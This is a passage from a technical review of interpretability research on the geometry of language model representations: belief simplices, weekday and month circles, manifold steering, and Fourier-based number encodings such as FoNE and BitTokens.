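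Jerpelea also asked how the eight states were arranged, which the belief simplex does not specify. The average activations for the states formed a ring, but this could have reflected the preceding tokens, which always came from a neighbouring state, so Jerpelea used only tokens from before a document's first switch. The ring vanished from the top two principal components, but a direct search found a circle that accounted for 38% of the variance among the averages. The true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 orders. Neighbouring states therefore lie closer together, and a template that placed all the corners at equal distances would lose that information.

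Pretrained models can also form beliefs about a process they first encounter in the prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested six open models on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes fitted to the last 5,000 positions recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, whereas shuffled beliefs gave very low scores. Overwriting the belief at the last ten positions shifted the predictions to match the new belief.

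These scores overstate how much the models track. Sequences with only short-range patterns also scored surprisingly high for three of the four families of processes, so recent letters account for part of the result. The probes were also fitted to a known target, so a shape was easier to find than in Levinson's search. Still, the interventions are much stronger evidence than anything from natural text. The findings also pose a problem for templates, because a designer can't reserve corners for a process that first appears in a user's prompt.

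### When the possibilities form a continuum

Real text comes from many sources, and a reader has to work out which one is active. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai) derives how this affects a simplex. If source 1 has probability 0.9 and source 2 has 0.1, the full belief consists of source 1's belief multiplied by 0.9 and source 2's multiplied by 0.1. Each source's simplex grows or shrinks with the evidence for that source. A constraint that made each source's coordinates add up to one would erase these weights, unless the network stored them elsewhere.

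The simplex becomes impractical when the range of sources is continuous. A coin might have any bias between 0 and 1, so the simplex would need infinitely many corners. But Ray and colleagues point out that an observer needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. The possible beliefs therefore form a surface with two parameters.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a similar case in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and it had to infer the mean and the standard deviation, or spread. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely followed the true distribution. Changing the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100 moved the activations along a smooth curve. Changing the spread with the mean fixed at 500 gave a second curve, roughly at right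 angles to the first. Llama, LFM and OLMo models of other sizes formed similar curves.

Linear probes distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, even though the values lie on a curve. The direction that separates neighboring values changes along the curve, so a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby values.

The curvature matters for steering. Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to 500. When they pushed activations straight toward the average for 700, the predicted mean reached 500 but the spread grew far beyond 100. When they followed a smooth curve through the averages for the intermediate means, the spread stayed much closer to 100. Following the changing probe directions also worked, but only between about 300 and 500.

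The model sometimes leaves the curve that corresponds to a spread of 100. When the mean of the input jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. A hard constraint to the curve would have prevented this temporary increase in uncertainty.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to build the whole surface of beliefs from the two curves. Writing c(μ, σ) for the average activation at mean μ and spread σ, they estimated

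c(μ, σ) ≈ c(500, 100) + [c(μ, 100) − c(500, 100)] + [c(500, σ) − c(500, 100)]

This assumes that changing the mean has the same effect at every spread, and the estimates missed the true averages. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the mean and the spread interact, which would make sense because moving the mean by 100 changes a distribution with a spread of 20 almost completely, but one with a spread of 200 only slightly. A template made of two separate curves would therefore be wrong for most combinations of mean and spread.

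An independent reproduction with the same model confirmed the two curves, the difference between the steering methods, and the failure of the combined surface, whose errors grew with distance from the point where the curves cross. It did not obtain the reported accuracy for estimating a probe from its neighbours, even with the original code.

### What a simplex could hold

*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) examines beliefs more typical of ordinary reading than those about bell curves or three exclusive states. Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated six emotions after each sentence. Linear probes predicted the ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without being asked for ratings. The distances between emotions resembled those in human judgements of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. Steering toward sadness also raised anger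 and lowered happiness. A story can be both sad and frightening, so the ratings don't have to add up to one. A simplex with one corner per emotion would therefore impose a trade-off that the data don't have.

A midpoint also means different things on a simplex and on a curve. The point halfway between two corners of a simplex represents uncertainty about which corner is correct. If a mean of 300 and a mean of 700 were equally probable, each with a spread of 100, the combined prediction would have a mean of 500 and a spread of about 224. The point halfway along the curve represents confidence that the mean is 500, so the spread is still 100.

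A large enough simplex can contain both, since a list of probabilities for the numbers from 0 to 999 is a point in a simplex with 1,000 corners. But it would be as loose a constraint as the sphere was for the clock, because it would allow the curved surface of bell curves without producing it. A smaller simplex, with one corner per hidden state, is a more useful template when a variable has a few mutually exclusive values. For natural text, the only evidence that models form such simplices on their own is five candidates from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The evidence for curved belief surfaces is much stronger, though it comes from lists of numbers.

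## Weekdays and months on a circle

The circle of weekdays is the standard example of a curved feature in a language model, and unlike the belief surfaces, models learn it from ordinary text. Researchers agree that activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a loop, and that those for the twelve months do too. They disagree about whether the points between the days represent anything and whether models use the loop to calculate. Both questions matter to anyone who wants to copy the circle into a new model.

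### Circles in an SAE dictionary

Engels and colleagues found the circles without searching for weekdays. They first considered how an SAE would represent a circle. Two dictionary directions can span the circle's plane, but most points would then need both, and SAE training penalises every active direction. Training therefore favours many directions spread around the circle, so that one or a few neighbouring directions can reconstruct any point. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so clustering the dictionary by similarity should group them together.

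They sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results with PCA. Of the roughly 500 clusters they inspected by eye, three formed clear circles: weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found the weekdays and months again, but no other obvious example. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether the method misses most of them.

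In these plots, the circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present and sets the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Other words fall in the gaps of Mistral's circles, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

### Two tests for irreducibility

For Engels and colleagues, a feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts a and b in either of two ways:

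- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place come close to this.
- The cloud is a mixture. Some of the points lie in a slice with fewer dimensions, where b = 0, and the rest lie elsewhere. A feature with a separate direction for each breed of dog is a mixture, because a dog has only one breed.

Real data never fit either case exactly, so each has a score:

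S(f) = the minimum, over all rotations, of I(a; b)

M(f) = the maximum, over all v and c, of the share of points with |v·f + c| < ε × RMS(v·f + c)

I(a; b) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a reveals about b and is zero if they are independent. The second score is the largest share of points that a narrow band can capture. The vector v and the number c set the band's angle and position, RMS is the root mean square over all the points, and ε is 0.1. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores, the weekdays came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th.

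Strictly, seven exact points would count as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues treat irreducibility as a matter of degree, and they note that points between the days would make the circle a better example of irreducibility. The scores are purely statistical, so a high rank doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

They went on to propose a multi-dimensional version of the superposition hypothesis, which gives each feature a subspace in place of a single direction. The activation for input t becomes

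x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + V₃f₃(t) + …

where fᵢ(t) lists the coordinates of an irreducible feature, or is zero if the feature is absent, and the matrix Vᵢ places those coordinates in activation space. Every direction in one feature's subspace is nearly at right angles to every direction in another's. The number of subspaces that provably fit still grows exponentially with the width of the model, but the guaranteed exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension. If the hypothesis holds, a designer could shape one feature's block of directions and barely disturb the rest.

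### Changing the day in the middle of a calculation

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The prompts combined each of the seven days with every step from one to seven, and each of the twelve months with every step from one to twelve.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
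|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Mistral's wrong answers about months were close to the right ones, and 17 of the 19 were exactly one month early. Yet neither Mistral nor Llama could do the same sums when they were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

To change the day represented inside the model, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. For a prompt about Monday, they then substituted the point for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation. The circle's two coordinates are therefore nearly sufficient to specify which day the question is about.

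The plane from the SAE cluster also worked, although it came from general text and was not fitted to these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, it was slightly less effective than the plane from the fitted probe. At layer 6, the SAE plane still worked well, but the layer-8 probe had almost no effect.

Engels and colleagues also tried points from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius, and concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. All these edits concern the day in the question, so they show where the model gets "Monday" from but not how it adds two days.

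### Steering around the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) took activations from layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, one for each weekday.

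The model's outputs also form a loop. When the answer is Tuesday, most of the remaining probability goes to Monday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through these output distributions and found that distances along it correlated with distances along the activation curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. With straight-line distances between the activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53.

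They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 small steps. Along the curve, the probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. For days three apart, the line passes close to the centre of the loop, much as the line from 12 to 6 did on the clock. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that the straight path can even favour words that aren't days.

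Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from the loop of natural outputs along each path. For weekdays, the average was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output loop and using an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

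To fit the curve, an analyst has to label the activations and supply their cyclic order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) did neither in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They gave their method the seven weekday names but not their order, and trained a network to place activations close together when the model's outputs were similar. The resulting paths stayed closer to natural outputs than the baselines did, by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months. The comparison is uneven because their method overwrites all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the fitted curve overwrites only a 64-dimensional part. Their method also did worse than the baselines for letters and ages. Still, the weekday result suggests that smooth steering doesn't depend on an imposed calendar order.

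### Seven spokes

Layer 28 is so close to the output that a smooth response there may reveal little about how the model represents days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2 and used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation of the day's token around the curve at constant speed and measured the effect at the final full stop. The output changed in steps, hardly changing near each day and changing rapidly in between. The steps also appeared with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, so the different prompts don't explain the disagreement.

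Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, as the change at layer 28 caused by a tiny change at layer 2. Earlier experiments had found that small changes have less effect when made to the kinds of activation a model normally produces. In the plane around the curve, sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. The regions of low sensitivity stretched outward from the days like spokes, which fits Engels and colleagues' finding that only the angle matters.

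The size of the effect depends heavily on direction. For movement along the curve, Llama-3.1-8B was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, Mistral 7B 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. With all directions combined, sensitivity between the days was only 12% higher in Llama, 30% in Mistral and 1% in GPT-2 XL. The steps are clear in Llama and Mistral, but the contrast on the map is much fainter than the word "spokes" suggests, and in GPT-2 XL it almost disappears.

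If the representation includes the points between days on the circle, some input, most obviously a time of day, should produce activations there. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activation toward Monday and "very late" shifts it toward Wednesday, as though the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts with clock times, but the largest was 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

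They then tested whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a direction that separates early from late but doesn't run along the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day in directions other than those along the circle.

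Uncertainty is another candidate, since points between the corners of a belief simplex represent it. Gupta and colleagues varied the balance between two days in sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". Individual activations stayed near the spoke of one day or the other, but moved toward the centre as the balance became more even, from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius for days two apart. Only their average lies between the spokes, so plots of averages can mislead. For neighbouring days, the spokes are too close together to separate the two groups clearly.

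Finally, Gupta and colleagues took nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. At first the activations seemed to fill the gaps between the days, with a typical scatter of 0.65 radii around each day. But when the researchers swapped the other six names into each excerpt, they found that all seven points moved together. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters remained.

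This last test could hardly have found a continuum, since every excerpt ended in one of seven words. It also left out words such as "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had found in a gap in Mistral. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because they are a discrete concept, and they leave continuous concepts such as colours to future work. They add that the high sensitivity between the days could come from how the curve fills the gaps, and that nobody fully understands why low-sensitivity regions exist. Part of the pattern also comes from day names in the output, though seven peaks remained after they excluded those names. The tests of time and uncertainty don't depend on sensitivity, and they are the better evidence against a continuous ring.

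### August plus six is fourteen

A circle seems well suited to calendar arithmetic because January follows December and adding six months is half a turn. Small transformers trained only on modular addition do use periodic representations to compute their answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead finds the month six months after August by adding 6 to 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

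They first located where the model does the calculation. For each task, they trained a method to find a small subspace (8 dimensions for months) that carries a single item, such as the starting month. If the subspace is right, copying its contents from one prompt to another should change that item and nothing else. They could swap the starting month or the number of steps separately at the last token just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, with success rates above 93%. Just after that block, they could no longer swap either cleanly, but they could swap the answer. The same happened for weekdays and hours. However, they found no reliable circle of answers at this token until layers 22 to 25.

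When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace at layer 18 from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to print 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in more than 60% of cases and never made the model name a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though both lead to March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month at that layer. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, made the model answer February.

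The model uses the same 28 neurons in the block, about 0.2% of the total, for arithmetic on months, weekdays and hours and for plain addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block left it at 86%. The 28 neurons represent the sum on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. None of the circles has a period of 7 or 12. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that training favours such reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters.

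The model's errors fit this account. If it rotated around a circle, passing December would be no harder than passing June. In fact it is much harder:

| Task | Correct when the sum stays within one cycle | Correct when it goes past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

These figures include questions that add as many as two full cycles. For "twenty months after October", the model gives the wrong month. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result from such failed questions into an addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. Much of the difficulty therefore comes after the addition, in converting the sum back to a month.

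Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model makes that conversion, and they studied only one model and only questions that count forward. They had to enlarge the number circles tenfold to steer the answer through them. The results were also less consistent for weekdays than for months. The swaps worked best with Monday numbered 5, but steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0, and the researchers do not claim to understand the numbering.

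These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions, because the two groups edited different stages. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the day's own token in early layers, before the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, after the circle of answers had formed. Gupta and colleagues found a matching pattern across layers in the same model. Steering the day's token succeeded about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and had stopped working by layer 22, while steering at the answer position had no effect before layer 18. Llama-3.1-8B has a circle at the start and end of the calculation and ordinary numbers in the middle. At least for this model, that weakens Engels and colleagues' claim that the circles are the basic unit of computation for these questions.

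### What a circular template could copy

The order of the days is the safest feature to copy. It emerged from unlabelled SAE clusters, and Gupta and colleagues confirmed for every curve they fitted that the shortest closed route through the seven averages follows the calendar. A template would need seven target points in a plane, with neighbours about 0.87 radii apart and the most distant days about 1.95. These distances describe a regular heptagon, which only approximates the uneven spacing that models learn. A simplex with seven corners would lose the order, just as it would lose the ring of states in Jerpelea's experiment. A soft constraint on each day's average would work better than a hard rule keeping every activation on the circle, because the distance from the centre carries information about how strongly or how certainly the model represents the day.

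Copying a continuous ring would also mean specifying what the gaps between points represent, and for weekdays the model provides little to copy. A designer could use the gaps to represent time of day, but that would be a new representation, since Llama represents time of day elsewhere. It would also be risky to interpret a position between Monday and Tuesday as "Monday night" or as uncertainty between the two days.

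The mechanism is the hardest part to copy, because in Llama it isn't circular in the way the calendar is. Forcing the result of layer 18 onto a circle of twelve months would merge 3 with 15, which the shared addition neurons keep apart. A network that rotated around an imposed circle would handle sums that pass December correctly, so it might do better than Llama's method. But the shape alone would not make a network rotate, as GPT-2's failure at these questions shows.

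## Periodic number representations, found and built in

To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this using circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which are part of how it represents ordinary numbers. Researchers had found similar circles in other models two years earlier, and they later built such circles into new models by hand. This makes numbers the clearest case of a learned geometry being used as a template.

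### Waves in the number embeddings

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers of up to 260, which it learned to do with 99.7% accuracy. They studied the model with Fourier analysis, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves. One such sequence is the value of a single embedding coordinate for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In GPT-2-XL, waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with period 10 has the same value for all numbers that share a last digit.

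The same periods appeared while the model worked on a sum. For 15 + 93, one feed-forward block raised the scores of all even numbers, while most others favoured numbers close to 108. To see whether the model needed both kinds of contribution, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones from the outputs of its blocks. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Waves removed | From all blocks | From attention only | From feed-forward blocks only |
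|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Fast | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

Without slow waves in the feed-forward blocks, the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. The slow waves therefore determine the answer's approximate size, and the fast waves determine its last digit.

Training on addition alone did not produce the fast waves. A GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on the same sums had none. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% from scratch. But when Zhou and colleagues gave it a frozen, pretrained embedding table and started all the other weights at random, it reached 100% in each of five runs. Freezing the table was a crude way of imposing a learned geometry. The table also contained everything else from pretraining,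 so the result can't be attributed to the waves alone.

### Adding by rotation

A cosine and a sine with the same period T place each number a on a circle, at an angle of 360° × a/T. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle separately. For 18 + 64:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 64 | Sum of the angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, the same as 144° | remainder 2 |
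| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, the same as 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 64.8° | 230.4° | 295.2° | 82 |

The circles of 2 and 5 together also determine the last digit. For example, a number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 ends in 2 or 7, and if it is even, it ends in 2. There is no carrying, because the angles on the circle of 100 already include the units.

The smaller circles may help a model tell neighbouring numbers apart. The circle of 100 has a separate place for every number below 100, but neighbours are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 82 into 81 or 83. Neighbours are 36° apart on the circle of 10 and 180° apart on the circle of 2. Goodfire favours this explanation but considers the question open.

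Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found this arrangement in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B for the numbers from 0 to 99. They added a straight line for overall size and called the result a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix C places the nine values in the activation space.

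To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, close to the 8.34 from patching in the whole original activation. Patching in nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix was a poorer description for other operations. It raised the score by 5.16 for multiplication by 1.5, compared with 6.65 for the principal components, and by 4.55 for whole-number division by 5, compared with 5.24.

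These interventions matter because a peak at some period doesn't by itself show that a model has usable information about digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in several architectures, and even in how often each number occurs in text.

Rotation also requires multiplication inside the network, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the blocks that build the sum use the cosine identity, but they could not isolate the step. Feucht and colleagues came closer to isolating it in Llama, where the 28 addition neurons fall into clusters that each compute the sum for one period.

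### FoNE: writing the circles in by hand

Zhou and colleagues had ended their 2024 paper by suggesting that constraints on training could help models learn Fourier features. Their next method supplied the features directly. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, replaced every number in a text with one placeholder token, whatever its length, and calculated that token's Fourier Number Embedding from the number's value:

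φ(x, T) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

FoNE(x) = (φ(x, 10), φ(x, 100), φ(x, 1000), …)

There is one pair of coordinates for each digit, and digits after the decimal point use the periods 1, 0.1 and so on. With room for two digits, the encoding of 18 is

FoNE(18) = (cos 288°, sin 288°, cos 64.8°, sin 64.8°) ≈ (0.31, −0.95, 0.43, 0.90)

The model pads this with zeros to the width of its activations and adds it to the placeholder's learned embedding.

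When the model predicts the placeholder as its next token, a separate step reads the digits from the last activation, again one pair of coordinates at a time. It compares each pair with the ten points φ(0, 10) to φ(9, 10) and picks the digit with the largest dot product. For instance, if the first pair is (0.4, 0.8), the digit 2 scores 0.88, 1 scores 0.79 and 3 scores 0.64, so the number's last digit is 2. Training treats each digit as a separate ten-way classification.

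This step does not exactly reverse the encoding. On the circle of 100, the number 18 lies 1.8 tenths of the way round, closer to the point for 2 than to the point for 1, so the decoder would turn the unmodified encoding of 18 into 28. A network that only rotated would get 18 + 64 right but would output 97 for 18 + 69. To reach full accuracy, the layers between the encoding and the decoder must also learn to round the tens down.

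FoNE also simplifies what pretrained models learn by leaving out the straight line and the circles with periods 2 and 5. Adding those circles back made almost no difference to accuracy, but replacing the base of 10 with 5 cut accuracy on decimal addition from 100% to 1.5%, because remainders after division by 5 don't distinguish 2 from 7.

### What the encoding gained

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic and compared FoNE with three other ways of representing numbers. The first gives each digit its own token, and the second splits a number into the chunks of up to three digits that Llama's tokeniser uses. The third, xVal, multiplies one learned vector by the number's value.

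| Method | Tokens for the longest number in decimal addition | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| Single digits | 7 | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Chunks of digits | 3 | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 1 | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

The difference was larger when data were scarce. For six-digit decimal addition, a model with 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 examples, while the methods that split numbers needed 409,600. Training was also faster, taking 3 minutes 18 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 11 minutes 48 seconds when numbers were split into single digits.

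A clean copy of the digits is enough for good accuracy, and FoNE's circles make learning faster and remove the remaining errors. Zhou and colleagues also tried writing each digit as a plain value in its own coordinate, so that 567 became (5, 6, 7). This reached 99.3% accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better in six. Normalisation, the rescaling of activations that transformers apply between layers, makes 888 and 999 almost identical in the plain code. On a circle, the digit depends on the angle, which rescaling does not change.

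In an expanded version of the paper, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the geometry has to match the way people write numbers. They kept the numbers in decimal but replaced the powers of 10 with powers of each base from 7 to 13. Accuracy on addition was 17.7% with base 7 and 1.1% with base 13. With bases 11 and 12, addition was almost perfect, but accuracy on multiplication fell to 79% and 54%, compared with 99% for base 10. When they rewrote the numbers in base 5, a base period of 5 reached 100% accuracy within six passes. The best circles therefore depend on how the numbers are written as well as on the numbers themselves.

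They also tested whether the encoding interferes with ordinary language. Models with 117 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, reached a perplexity of 46.8 with FoNE, 48.7 with single digits and 52.6 with a standard tokeniser. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the methods split the text into different numbers of tokens. A fairer comparison counts only word tokens in passages that also contain numbers. FoNE's lead was larger there, at 46.9 against 55.9 for single digits and 67.4 for the standard tokeniser.

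Adding the circles to an existing model helped much less. The perfect scores came from networks trained from scratch on one kind of sum. Zhou and colleagues also kept the ordinary tokens of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, attached a simplified form of FoNE and continued training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text. Accuracy on four-digit addition was 59.0%, compared with 51.4% for the same model trained further without FoNE. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were nearly the same.

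### The trouble with multiplication

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argue that sines and cosines suit addition and serve multiplication badly. Their argument, which first appeared in October 2025, starts from the property that makes addition easy. If each pair of coordinates is treated as one complex number, the encoding F satisfies

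F(x + y) = F(x) ⊙ F(y)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each circle of the sum depends only on the same circle of the two inputs.

No such rule exists for products. To multiply 18 by 64, a network could multiply the angle of 18 on each circle by 64, but it represents 64 only as another set of angles and would first have to work out how large it is. The alternative is long multiplication. The product 1,152 is 8 × 4, plus ten times (1 × 4 + 8 × 6), plus a hundred times 1 × 6, so a single place in the answer can depend on several pairs of digits. Kreitner and colleagues prove that no shortcut exists when coordinates have limited precision, so a network has to decode the angles into digits, combine the digits, carry, and encode the result again.

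Researchers tried placing the logarithm of each number on the circles. This turns multiplication into rotation, because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y, but addition loses its simple rule. They also tried giving a network both the original and the logarithmic encoding and letting it choose between them, without success.

Their alternative, BitTokens, copies the format in which computers store numbers. It uses 64 coordinates, one per bit, with 1 for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the fraction. For example, it stores 18 as 1.125 × 2⁴. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents and multiplying their fractions, and the network can use every bit without decoding anything first. Additional coordinates hold the reciprocal, here 1/18, to help with division.

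Kreitner and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on web text and six number tasks at once. The numbers ranged from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and had up to 15 significant digits. Models using BitTokens were nearly perfect at comparisons, addition, multiplication and division, while those using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division.

This result is compatible with the 98.56% that Zhou and colleagues reported for multiplication. Their networks were trained on one operation at a time, using whole numbers with products of at most eight digits. The proof lists the steps that multiplication requires, and a network can evidently learn them when the numbers are short. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding's shape, because BitTokens included the reciprocal and used base 2, both of which improved results in Kreitner and colleagues' tests. Multiplying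 in bits still requires combining digits and carrying.

BitTokens has its own weaknesses. The numbers 7 and 8 are adjacent, but their last four bits, 0111 and 1000, differ in every place, so training can heavily penalise a nearly correct answer. Methods that write the answer over several tokens did better on averages, and every method had difficulty with standard deviations and powers. Kreitner and colleagues tested only small models.

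The best encoding in this comparison does not copy a known learned geometry, since pretrained language models are not known to store numbers in this binary form. A designer can also keep the circles and add information they lack. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) uses an encoder that adds separate features for a number's sign and the logarithm of its size to circles with periods from 0.001 to 10¹². The logarithm indicates the number's rough size, as the line does in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix.

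### Why the copy worked

Numbers are unusually easy to build in. A simple program can find them in a text and read off their exact values, so nobody had to label examples or train a probe. Decimal notation also fixes the periods in advance. A belief simplex for natural text has neither advantage. Unlike the points between days on the circle of weekdays, every point on FoNE's circle of 100 has a definite meaning; for example, the point halfway between 18 and 19 is 18.5.

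The constraint also covers very little of the network. A six-digit whole number takes up 12 coordinates of one token's embedding, leaving the rest free for other uses. The decoder prescribes a geometry for the last activation only where the next token is a number. Between these two points, the layers can arrange their activations in any way that suits the task. That freedom is needed to round down the tens after an addition, and even more to break numbers into digits for a multiplication. Forcing every layer to keep to the number circles could have blocked both, much as a strict belief simplex would have blocked the intermediate sums in the Mess3 transformer.

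The same freedom limits how much the encoding helps with interpreting the model. In the zero-padded version, we know exactly which coordinates hold 18 at the input, but nothing keeps the number there after the first layer. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and the amount of data, and did not test whether their networks were easier to interpret. To follow a number through the middle layers, a researcher would still need the probes and patching that Kantamneni and Tegmark used on models with no imposed geometry.

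## Curves for counts, years, colours and other ordered concepts

Circles suit weekdays and decimal digits because both repeat. Most ordered quantities, such as ages, temperatures and positions in a line of text, only run from low to high. The activations that represent them often bend into extra dimensions, even though a straight line would seem to be enough. A study of how one model decides where to break a line of text gives the fullest explanation of what a model gains from the bending.

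### Counting the characters in a line

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict the next line break in such a text, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these, because each token arrives as an arbitrary number.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line. One of their prompts has an implicit limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model breaks the line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model writes it on the same line.

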